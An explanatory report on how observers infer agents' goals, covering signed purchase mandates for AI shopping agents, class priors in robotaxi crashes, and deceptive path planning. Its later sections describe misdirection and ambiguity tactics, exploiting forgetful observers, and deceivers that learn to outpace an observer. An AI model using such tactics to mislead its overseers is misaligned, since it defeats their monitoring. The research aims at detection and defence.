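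A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), shows how poorly an agent may represent its principal's wishes. Employees in six offices each offered a book and had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading, and their agents traded the books. Participants also ranked ten books, and each agent's ranking agreed with its person's on which of two books was better 61% of the time. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented. Even an observer that inferred an agent's goal perfectly would often have been wrong about what the person wanted.

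### Proving authority instead of inferring intent

Payment companies are trying to avoid relying on inference. One principle of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent must show a mandate, which is a digitally signed permission for a purchase. The signature makes any later change to the mandate detectable.

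Suppose someone tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent writes out the conditions, and a secure screen outside the language model's control shows them to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. The approval creates two open mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. When the price drops, the shop signs a description of the exact order. The agent then signs two closed mandates for that order and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks that the order fits the user's conditions, and the payment companies check the amount and method. If the user is present when the order is placed, they approve the final order directly.

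A mandate doesn't identify the agent's maker or operator. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* notes that other systems do this, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which adds a signed identity to each request the agent sends to a website. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) says that ERC-8004, another proposed standard, covers both an agent's identity and whether it has behaved well in the past.

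| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent identity | Which agent sent the request | Whether it intends to buy, and what its principal wants |
| Record of past behaviour | How the agent acted in earlier dealings | Whether it has the same principal or task this time |
| Open mandates | The conditions under which the agent may buy and pay | Why the user wants the goods, how urgently, and what other terms they would accept |
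| Closed mandates | Permission for one particular order and payment | What the buyer will do with the goods, and the most they would have paid |

The "intent" in these schemes is narrow, like the intent messages between aircraft, which convey only the direction of the next manoeuvre. A runner, a parent buying a present and a reseller could all sign the same mandate for the shoes. The $100 limit may not be the user's reservation price either, since they might pay $120 if asked. And an agent doesn't need to show a mandate until checkout, so when one is only asking questions, the headphone shop still can't tell a customer from a rival checking prices.

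A signature also doesn't guarantee that the agent understood the request. The protocol doesn't specify how an agent turns a conversation into conditions, so the user has to notice any mistake on the approval screen. Sometimes the company that provides the agent signs instead of the user, and the shop has to trust that the company got the user's approval.

The protocol is designed to keep the buyer's limits private. Agents must show each party only the conditions it needs to check, and the budget belongs in the payment mandate, which the shop doesn't normally receive. However, the rules allow a shop to act as its own payment processor, and it could then see the budget when it checked the payment. That would be too late to raise the price of that order, but it could affect what the shop charged the same customer next time.

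These standards are still developing. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords, announced it would build on AP2 and on Mastercard's related Verifiable Intent framework. It wants to let services confirm that an agent is acting for an authenticated user and within set limits. If the limits are ambiguous, for example because the user didn't name a specific product, AP2 lets the shop ask the user to return and confirm the order.

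## When is it safe to judge an agent by its class?

An observer often knows an actor's class before seeing the actor do much. A car's software may label a shape as a pedestrian in a fraction of a second, and a shop's agent may know which company runs a visiting agent before they start bargaining. A class-based prior is the observer's initial assumption, based on such a label, about how the actor will behave.

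An observer that ignores an agent's class still needs a starting probability for each goal the agent might have. Using the same probabilities for every road user amounts to putting lorries, cyclists and toddlers in a single class. The designer can only choose how finely to divide the classes and how readily the observer revises a class-based estimate in response to an agent's behaviour.

Under Bayes' rule, a prior matters less as evidence comes in, unless the prior is zero. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, well away from a crossing. Every half second, the observer sees a movement that is four times as likely if the pedestrian is about to cross as if they are not. The table shows the probability that the pedestrian is about to cross, starting from three different priors.

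| Prior | After 0.5 s | After 1 s | After 1.5 s | After 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 94% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 50 | 8% | 25% | 57% | 84% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the observer starts with a 1 in 50 prior that the person will cross, it needs 1.5 seconds of evidence before it considers crossing more likely than not. A car at 45 mph travels 30 metres in that time. The prior therefore matters most in short encounters. An observer with a prior of zero would still rule out a crossing even if the person were halfway across the road.

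### Types of behaviour within a class

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* describes a family of methods called type-based reasoning, which game theorists began studying in the 1960s. A type is a complete model of an agent's behaviour that gives the probability of each action the agent might take next, based on everything that has happened so far. For example, one type of pedestrian waits for a gap in the traffic, and another steps out while looking at a phone. The observer assigns each type a prior probability and updates it after every action. This is quicker than learning an unfamiliar agent's behaviour from scratch, because the observer only has to find the closest match on a list.

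A class can contain many types. A careful observer uses the label "pedestrian away from a crossing" to set the prior over types, perhaps 98% for waiting and 2% for stepping out. Using the label to pick one type and rule out the rest is dangerous.

In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) extend a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer to show when type-based reasoning works. They prove that the observer's predictions will eventually come as close as one likes to the true probabilities if the actor keeps to one type, that type is on the observer's list, and every type on the list starts with a probability above zero. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, which is a serious gap for an observer with two seconds to decide.

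An observer can also make accurate predictions without identifying the agent's type. In one example, two types cooperate for as long as the observer does. If the observer stops, one type has a 10% chance of retaliating forever and the other has a 50% chance. Once retaliation starts, the two types behave identically, so the observer can predict every later move without learning for certain which type it provoked.

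The method can fail completely when an actor switches types. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the actor picks between them at random each round. Once the actor has played both A and B, each type has given zero probability to an action that occurred. Both types then have a likelihood of zero, and Bayes' rule can't assign them probabilities. Adding each type's probabilities over time, instead of multiplying them, avoids this problem but introduces another error. If an actor always plays A, and the list also includes a type that plays A half the time, the normalized sums settle at two-thirds for the correct type and one-third for the wrong one, however long the observer watches.

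Even a prior that fades quickly can have lasting effects. Albrecht and colleagues tested ten ways of setting priors in 78 simple two-player games. The observer's list of ten possible types always included the true one, which the observer often identified within three to five rounds and usually within 20. Yet the choice of prior affected payoffs even in games that lasted 100 or 10,000 rounds, because the observer's early moves had shaped how the other player responded. Similarly, if a car stops for a pedestrian because of a mistaken first guess, the pedestrian may decide to cross, and correcting the guess a second later won't undo that.

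### When the true type is missing

A wrong list of types is sometimes harmless. In another example from Albrecht and colleagues, an actor alternates between left and right, and the observer tries to make the same choice at the same time. The observer's list contains one type that always goes right and another that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" on the second move, so the observer succeeds on that move.

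Now suppose the list contains only a type that alternates in the opposite order, starting with right. The observer chooses the wrong side every time, yet always expects to succeed on the next move. This could continue forever because the list contains no other type. Adding a model that learns from the actor's behaviour would eventually stop these repeated mistakes. An observer can also do well without the true types on its list if similar ones are there, as in a simulated pursuit game described in the 2017 survey.

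As with a list of goals, a wrong list of types can't be detected from the posterior. Albrecht and colleagues therefore test whether a type could plausibly have produced the observed behaviour. In their illustration, an actor chooses five times among three possible actions, and a type gives the chosen actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. None of these is zero, so no single action rules the type out.

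One of their scores divides each of these probabilities by the probability of the type's most likely action at that moment, then averages the results. The five actions score 0.47. If the type were correct, the expected score would be 0.81, and a score of 0.47 or lower would occur about once in 300 cases. An observer that rejects every type on its list can switch to a plan that limits the damage in the worst case. Albrecht and colleagues recommend using such tests alongside other evidence.

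### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV in which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

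The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's records. According to its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted its goal and possible paths. It generally gave vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

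The software also used an object's previous positions, known as its tracking history, to predict its path. But whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the history from before the change.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
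| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around it; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
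| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software detected the woman almost six seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, so it didn't brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

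The *Vehicle Automation Report* slightly overstates the role of assumptions about classes when it says the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains that the software might have predicted a crossing from the pedestrian's speed and direction if it had kept classifying her as one. The missing goal would then have mattered less.

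Losing the tracking history was a more obvious fault, since a change of label doesn't change where an object has been. But keeping the history might not have been enough. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying the woman as a bicycle, so it had up to a second of continuous history. At walking pace, she would have moved more than a metre sideways in that time, yet the software still predicted a path along the left lane, apparently because it gave more weight to the goal it assumed for a bicycle than to her movement.

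The car also needed that second to brake in time. The software limited how hard and how suddenly the car could brake. Within those limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. A correct prediction at 2.5 seconds would have left just enough time.

Uber later updated the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. When the company replayed the sensor data through the new version, the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The new version included other changes too, so the replay doesn't show how much keeping the history helped.

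The prediction failure was only part of the cause. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking without fully replacing it. Uber knew the software was unfinished and relied on the operator to correct the software's mistakes.

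### A hidden bus front and a pickup on tow

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from the robotaxi company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had detected both halves of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. The rear half then blocked the car's view of the front half. The bus slowed, but the software predicted that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late. Cruise updated the software in 300 vehicles two days later.

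This failure depended on the type of vehicle, since an ordinary bus has no separate front half to track. But the assumption that the two halves move together was correct. The mistake was to use it only to predict the rear's motion from the front's. If the visible rear is slowing, the hidden front must be slowing too, so the software had direct evidence against its prediction and gave it too little weight.

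The other recall followed two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car struck the pickup, and a second Waymo car struck it several minutes later. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of how the pickup would move, but gives no cause for that error.

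A plausible explanation is that the software expected the pickup either to go where its wheels pointed or to follow directly behind the tow truck. Both are good assumptions for most vehicles. If so, the failure resembled Tempe more than the bus collision, because the software would have predicted the behaviour of a normal member of the class when its sensors showed something else.

The physical limits of an actor's class are usually a safer basis for prediction than assumed goals, but the two recalls show that those limits still depend on the situation. A pickup can't normally travel sideways, but it can when it is being towed.

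### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In the closest recent parallel, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses in late 2025 but then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing and their stop signs were extended. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for these signals. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says the software treated buses as priority vehicles, which it should avoid obstructing. The software sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path.

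Keeping out of a bus's way is usually sensible, but a bus that is letting children on or off isn't trying to go anywhere. The rule had existed for some time, but it caused a problem only after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. A class-based rule can therefore seem safe for years because another part of the system prevents it from applying in the wrong situation.

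Waymo finished updating its 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025 and reported no collisions. But The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began investigating in November 2026 whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. The period after the update was much longer, though, so the count alone doesn't show that the rate stayed the same.

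At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that other vehicles then drove past the bus, which prompted the car to ask a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB found that six vehicles passed the bus in total. The car's first response was correct, and the misleading evidence came from other drivers and then from the remote worker, so letting new evidence overrule a prior is an improvement only if the evidence is good.

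Some other failures look similar but have little to do with class. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) concerns cars that creep out of a driveway and then stop. When a Zoox robotaxi was travelling at more than 40 mph, its software could be too confident that the other car would keep going, and it planned around that prediction. One of the robotaxis collided with a car in Las Vegas in April 2025. Creeping forward and stopping are both normal for a car in a driveway, so the fault was in the confidence of the prediction.

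Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a fault similar to the one at Tempe, where the software lost an object's past movements. An e-scooter rider hit a stationary robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it, and the robotaxi then began to move. It didn't touch the rider, but Zoox found that its software could lose track of a person lying next to the vehicle, not just the person's past movements. In both cases, tracking data from the previous few seconds would have been better evidence than the latest reading.

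A more recent recall, described by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo issued it in November 2026, partly because the vehicles didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. A police officer directing traffic is a rare kind of pedestrian, one whose gestures drivers must obey. The vehicles may have treated officers as ordinary pedestrians, or recognised them and misread their signals.

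### What class priors are good for

The strongest reason to use class priors is that they let an observer act before it has seen any behaviour. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing a road in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo said the child's injuries were minor. NHTSA says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and it is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. The car couldn't have inferred the child's goal before it could see the child, but it could have used the knowledge that children are likely to be near a school and sometimes run into the road.

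Extra caution can also be dangerous. Zoox reports that one of its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard for a nearby cyclist in Las Vegas in April 2024, and a motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Slowing down gently near a school is a better use of a prior than braking sharply for every cyclist, because it gives other road users time to respond.

Class priors are also essential for judging rare threats. Suppose one drone in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 95% of hostile drones and 5% of harmless ones. The probability that a flagged drone is hostile is:

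0.0001 × 0.95 / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) = 0.0019

That is about 0.2%, a tenth of the figure in the earlier example, where one silent drone in 1,000 was hostile. An observer that ignored this base rate and started from even odds would put the probability at 95%.

If further alarms were independent, they could overcome the low prior. A second would raise the probability to 3.5%, a third to 41% and a fourth to 93%. But repeated alarms about the same drone are rarely independent. A harmless drone that circles a building to inspect its roof may trigger the detector on every lap, and the fourth alarm then adds almost no evidence to the first.

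Dividing drones into smaller classes can help more. Suppose 100,000 drones fly past a site in a year, and ten are hostile. Only 10,000 of the drones broadcast no identity, but they include nine of the hostile ones. A drone that sets off an alarm has a 1.7% chance of being hostile if it is silent, compared with 0.02% if it identifies itself. If guards investigate only the alarms about silent drones, they have about 500 cases instead of 5,000, and on average they still find 8.55 of the 9.5 hostile drones that the detector flags.

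### Who bears the errors

In this example, almost all of the 500 investigations involve harmless operators, and all of those operators fly silent drones. Although the detector is equally accurate for both classes, a harmless operator has a 5% chance of being investigated if the drone is silent and no chance if it identifies itself. Judging by class can therefore subject only one group to false alarms, even when the statistics are correct.

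Whether judging an agent by its class is fair depends partly on how serious an investigation is and whether people can reasonably leave the group. Most drone operators could fit a transmitter, so a quick check of those without one seems acceptable. But someone in a wheelchair can't choose to move like other pedestrians, and a car that predicts their path badly puts them at risk every time they cross a road.

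Average accuracy can hide this kind of problem. Suppose a predictor is wrong about 1% of ordinary pedestrians and 20% of people pushing bicycles, who make up one pedestrian in 1,000. Its overall error rate is 1.02%, and eliminating the extra errors would lower that only to 1%. Developers need to measure errors separately for unusual road users and may have to seek out recordings of them, because ordinary driving data will contain few.

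Automation can also make the errors more consistent. Human drivers misjudge an unusual pedestrian in different ways, and some don't misjudge them at all, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake, as in the two Waymo collisions with the same pickup. A company can correct the whole fleet with one update, but until then every car misjudges the same people.

A class prior can also prevent the observer from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Suppose a shop's agent refuses to deal with agents from an unfamiliar company because one in ten of them turned out to be checking prices for a rival. The other nine lose the chance to buy, and the shop never finds out if the proportion changes. Asking every unfamiliar agent for a small refundable deposit would harm honest buyers less than refusing them, and would produce new evidence about each agent.

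Actors may also respond by imitating a trusted class. If all the hostile operators in the drone example started broadcasting plausible identities, guards who investigated only silent drones would find none of them, while still investigating about 500 harmless operators a year. Hostile drones would disappear from the guards' records. To discover the change, the guards would have to check some of the drones they had been trusting.

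## How well does goal inference hold up against deception?

A hostile operator can give a drone a false identity, and can also fly it along a path that suggests the wrong destination. The second tactic is called deceptive planning. The actor uses goal recognition in reverse, working out what an observer would infer from each possible step and then picking steps that lead to the wrong inference. For example, if the observer expects efficient routes, the actor can start along an efficient route to a different destination.

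### Ambiguity and misdirection

Under the usual definition, a step is deceptive if it leaves some false goal looking at least as likely to the observer as the true one. Masters and Sardina proposed this definition in 2017, and *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) builds on it. The definition depends on the observer's method and ignores the actor's intentions. In the Noisy Walk problem, for instance, most of the actor's steps towards E were deceptive in this sense, although the actor wasn't trying to mislead anyone. An observer can't apply the definition during an encounter, because it would need to know the true goal.

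An agent can deceive an observer about its goal through ambiguity, by taking steps that suit several goals equally well, or through misdirection, by heading for a decoy, a false goal that it wants the observer to believe in. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) takes this distinction from the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who called the two methods "hiding the true" and "showing the false".

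Liu and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with a driver in Paris who has three possible destinations and takes a road that makes some progress towards all of them. Their ambiguous actor considers only actions that bring it closer to its true goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain about that goal. When a decoy goal stops being plausible, the actor drops it and keeps using the others. In a test, 69 participants identified the true goal less reliably than with an honest actor, but the goal became clearer as they saw more actions.

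Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, give each kind of deception a score, which the actor tries to keep low:

misdirection score = 1 + P(true goal) − P(most likely false goal)

ambiguity score = sum of the differences in probability between every pair of goals

Suppose the observer gives the true goal a probability of 10%, a decoy 80% and a third goal 10%. The misdirection score is 0.3, close to the minimum of zero. Counting each pair of goals once, the ambiguity score is 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 = 1.4. If the observer instead gives each goal a probability of one third, the misdirection score rises to 1 and the ambiguity score falls to zero.

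Misdirection is more dangerous for the observer than ambiguity. If the observer's beliefs are spread evenly over three possible destinations, it can tell that it doesn't know the goal, so it can guard all three or wait. But an observer that assigns 80% probability to the decoy can't tell from that belief that it is being deceived, because an honest actor going to the decoy would have produced the same belief.

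### How near the goal can deception last?

An actor can't keep a well-informed observer on the wrong goal indefinitely. Eventually it enters Masters and Sardina's radius around its true goal, within which that goal is always the most probable:

distance = (distance between the goals + start to true goal − start to decoy) / 2

With several decoys, the observer calculates the distance for each and uses the smallest. Suppose there is one decoy, 10 units from the true goal, and the actor starts 12 units from the true goal and 8 from the decoy. The calculated distance is then (10 + 12 − 8) / 2 = 7 units.

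Masters and Sardina's shortcut favours whichever goal the actor has made more progress towards. Suppose the actor starts 12 units from the true goal and 8 from the decoy. When it is 7 units from the true goal, it has made 5 units of progress towards it. The goals are 10 units apart, so the actor must be at least 3 units from the decoy and has made at most 5 units of progress towards that as well. If it moves one step closer to the true goal, the shortcut favours the true goal.

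On open ground, an actor that wants to deceive for as long as possible can walk to the point 7 units from the true goal and 3 from the decoy, then turn toward the true goal. This makes its journey 15.2 units instead of 12, or 27% longer. Going all the way to the decoy first would make the journey 18 units, and the deception would still end 7 units from the true goal.

The guarantee assumes that the true goal is on the observer's list, that the observer knows where the actor started, and that the goals have equal priors. It also assumes that travel takes the same effort in both directions, which isn't true of one-way streets or of a warehouse robot that can push boxes but not pull them. Unequal priors can weaken the guarantee or remove it. If the observer initially favours the decoy by 10 to 1, the distance shrinks to 5.8 when beta is 1. When beta is 0.1, the observer still favours the decoy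 by 2.5 to 1 after the actor has reached the true goal.

Even when the guarantee holds, the warning may come too late. If each unit is 100 metres and the actor is a drone flying at 20 metres per second, the observer has 35 seconds left. The most probable goal may also be only slightly more probable than the next. With equal priors and a beta of 0.1, the true goal has a probability of 55% when the drone is 6 units away and 80% when it arrives, so a guard who waits for 90% would not act before it arrives.

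### Observers with poor memories

Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, show that the limit can also fail when an observer has human weaknesses. They model an observer that carries its beliefs forward from step to step and grows more confident whenever the actor behaves as expected. In one example, an actor zigzags between two decoys before reaching its true goal. When the actor arrives, the ordinary formula gives the true goal a probability of 49%, more than either decoy, while the fallible observer gives it 4% and one of the decoys 96%.

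Masters, Kirley and Smith describe carrying beliefs forward as a more careful use of prior probabilities, but their version counts some evidence repeatedly. The cost difference at each step already covers the whole journey, so multiplying it by the previous belief counts the early steps again each time. With a fixed beta, an observer that added only the evidence from the latest step would reach the same answer as one that looked only at the actor's current position. They built the model to describe a human mistake, and it is more useful for that purpose. They cite an earlier experiment in which people settled on a goal too soon and kept believing in it when the evidence favored another.

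An observer that forgets where the actor started makes a different error, because it measures progress from the wrong place. In the earlier example, suppose the observer first remembers the actor when it is 4 units from the true goal and 8 from the decoy. The distance limit falls from 7 to (10 + 4 − 8) / 2 = 3. The same error occurs when a camera detects the actor late, even if every observation is stored.

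Limited attention also makes an observer easier to deceive. An observer that can follow only one event at a time tends to watch the more striking one, or the one that fits what it already believes. A deceiver can therefore draw attention to a false route, perhaps with a noisy accomplice, and take the real one unnoticed.

### Recognisers under attack

In *Mitigating Deception and Interference in Online Goal Recognition Systems* (2026), Serina, Chiari and colleagues tested two leading recognisers, ORL and CLERNet, against both kinds of deception. ORL counts landmarks, and CLERNet is a recurrent neural network similar to GRNet. Both update their answer after every action. The tests used 350 problems in each of four planning domains: stacking blocks, two kinds of delivery by truck, and delivery by truck and plane.

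The ambiguous actor first headed for a state roughly central to three similar goals, including its true one. The misdirecting actor first achieved a false goal, the one that shared the most landmarks with its true goal, and then turned to the true one. The table shows the percentage of all steps at which each recogniser ranked the true goal first.

| Recogniser | Honest actor | Ambiguous actor | Misdirecting actor |
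|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 43.6% | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| ORL with defence | 43.6% | 33.8% | 16.1% |
| CLERNet | 50.3% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| CLERNet with defence | 50.3% | 38.7% | 19.6% |

The lowest figures understate the recognisers' performance. While the actor is heading for the false goal, a sensible observer should believe that goal is the real one. If that stage takes 60% of the steps, a recogniser that identifies the real goal as soon as the actor turns towards it will still score only 40%. A fairer measure would be how many steps each recogniser needs after the turn to identify the real goal, which these figures don't show.

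The defence, called PAC-OGR, looks for goals the actor is moving away from. After each action, it adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining to each goal. For an actor heading efficiently towards a goal, this total stays level, because each step taken removes one from the remainder. If the actor makes no progress, the total rises by one per step, and if it moves directly away, by two. PAC-OGR fits a line to the recent totals and multiplies the recogniser's score for that goal by:

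1 − arctan(slope) / (π/2)

A level line leaves the score unchanged. A slope of one halves it, and a slope of two cuts it to 30%.

This explains why the defence helps so little against misdirection. Until the actor turns, the decoy's total stays level and the true goal's total may rise, so the defence can penalise the true goal. It can help only afterwards, when the decoy's total starts to climb. The defence raised ORL's score against misdirection by five percentage points and CLERNet's by one. The effect varied by domain. ORL's score rose from 13.3% to 21.5% in Driverlog, one of the truck domains, but fell from 8.4% to 7.9% in Logistics.

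The defence's effect on honest actors is uncertain. Serina and colleagues report identical scores for these actors with and without the defence, in every domain. That would be surprising if the defence had been running, since rescaling the scores should change at least a few rankings. The effect matters because most of the actors an observer watches will be honest.

Serina and colleagues also tested a third party that had a 10% to 20% chance of tampering with the observer's records at each step. Replacing real actions with false ones did the most damage, but ORL still scored 36.5% and CLERNet 44.7%. Both therefore performed much better with false records than with accurate records of a deceptive plan. PAC-OGR's separate filter for tampering removes an action if too few of its preconditions hold and later actions make too little use of its effects, but it made almost no difference on average.

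### Detecting a change of target

An observer that doesn't detect a deception at first can at least try to detect the change of target quickly. *Target Prediction Under Deceptive Switching Strategies via Outlier-Robust Filtering* (Meng, Li and Ornik, 2025) studies a simulated missile that aims at one of two targets and then switches to the other. The typical error in the observer's position readings, in each direction, is more than half the distance between the targets. About 2% of the readings are also outliers, which the method gives less weight.

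After each reading, the observer calculates how much better a switch explains the data than no switch. In one version, it raises an alarm when the odds of a switch reach a chosen level. To keep the chance of a false alarm to one in 1,000, it waits for odds of 999 to 1. In the second version, the observer doesn't need to know how likely a switch was to begin with. It adds up the evidence separately for each possible switching time and raises an alarm when the largest total passes a threshold.

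Fewer false alarms mean a longer wait. For the first version, when false alarms are rare, the average delay is approximately:

delay in readings = ln(1/a) / (φ + ln(1/(1 − d)))

Here a is the allowed chance of a false alarm, φ is the average evidence for the switch in each reading, and d is the chance of a switch at each reading if none has happened yet. If φ is 0.1 and d is 0.05, allowing one false alarm in 1,000 gives a delay of about 46 readings, and allowing one in 10,000 gives about 61.

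In 1,000 simulated runs in which the missile switched targets at the tenth reading, the observer was almost certain of the switch by the sixtieth. Meng and colleagues consider this early enough to act, but the observer knew both targets and exactly how the missile would steer towards each, which made the task much easier. The method detects only a change of target, so it can't distinguish deception from an honest change of mind.

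### Watching the eyes as well

A second source of evidence can help if it is harder to fake than movement. In *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, Le, Singh and Miller (2021) combined people's moves in two games with records of where they looked. In the simpler game, 30 people drove a vehicle across a grid to a marked square. The other was Ticket to Ride, a board game about claiming railway routes, which 40 people played in pairs.

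When players tried to deceive with their eyes, they looked longer at the decoy and avoided looking at the true goal. Their gaze also strayed further from the vehicle they were steering. Le and colleagues' model treats unusually long looks as a sign of deception, reduces the probability of the goal that attracted them, and assigns some probability to nearby goals. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true goal.

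| Game and behaviour | Moves only | Moves and gaze, assuming honest gaze | Moves and gaze, allowing for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, honest moves and gaze | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Grid, deceptive moves, natural gaze | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Grid, deceptive moves and gaze | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Ticket to Ride, natural gaze | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Ticket to Ride, deceptive gaze | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

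In the grid game, taking deceptive gaze at face value made the observer less accurate than ignoring it, and allowing for deception only brought accuracy back to about the level of using moves alone. Gaze did let the observer settle on the right answer earlier. In Ticket to Ride, gaze helped a great deal even when players were trying to deceive. Le and colleagues suggest that players could remember one square on a grid without looking at it but had to keep checking a map of North America to plan their routes, so gaze is most revealing when the task forces people to look.

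The test for deception may also flag honest people. Its threshold is 350 milliseconds, slightly longer than an average look, but the published formula applies it to the total time spent looking at a goal, so two ordinary looks of 300 milliseconds each would exceed it.

### When both sides learn

An observer that meets the same deceiver repeatedly can learn its habits. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 consecutive encounters on maps with five possible goals. The observer was a neural network first trained on honest journeys. In each encounter, it predicted the goal from roughly the first half of the deceiver's path, then trained on the whole path and the true goal.

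One deceiver used Liu and colleagues' ambiguity method throughout. The method worked well at first, because the observer had seen only honest travellers, but the observer soon learned to recognise the deceiver's typical paths. By the last encounter, the observer could identify the goal early in the journey. A second deceiver adjusted its behaviour after every encounter, but it was always responding to the previous version of the observer and gradually fell behind.

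A third deceiver, DeMP, stayed effective for much longer. It adjusted after each encounter, but it also learned from pairs of encounters how the observer tended to change, and chose a starting strategy that it could adapt quickly. Throughout the 400 encounters, the observer gave DeMP's true goal a lower probability than it gave any other deceiver's. DeMP's paths were slightly longer and became more varied over time. In another test, simulated pirates chased each deceiver towards the goal the observer thought most likely. They caught every type of deceiver more often as the observer gained experience, but the capture rate rose most slowly for DeMP.

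Both sides had information that real opponents might lack. The observer always learned the true goal, whereas a guard may never find out where an intruder was going. The deceiver received the observer's full set of probabilities after each encounter. Real deceivers would have to infer these from the observer's actions. An observer may therefore be able to slow their learning by keeping its predictions private and not reacting to every suspicion, though Cao and colleagues didn't test this.

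### Reasoning about each other's beliefs

An observer can try to allow for deception by modelling how the actor thinks about the observer. Suppose an actor is going to one of two buildings. A simple actor heads straight for its goal, so a simple observer assumes that the actor's goal is the building it is heading towards. An actor that expects a simple observer heads for the wrong building first. An observer that expects this trick infers the opposite building, but is then wrong about every actor that heads straight for its goal.

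Interactive POMDPs formally represent such chains. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that can't see everything relevant to its decision, so it assigns probabilities to the possible situations and updates them as it acts and observes. In the interactive version, the observer also assigns probabilities to what the actor wants, how it chooses and what it believes, including what it believes about the observer. Those beliefs can include further beliefs, so the designer has to stop the chain at some depth. With ten possible models of the other agent at each of three levels, there are already 1,000 combinations.

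The observer can assign a probability to each depth instead of settling on one. If 90% of actors go straight to their goal and 10% always start towards the wrong building, an actor's starting direction points to its goal 90% of the time, and the observer should mostly trust it. But deceivers will change their trick once observers allow for it.

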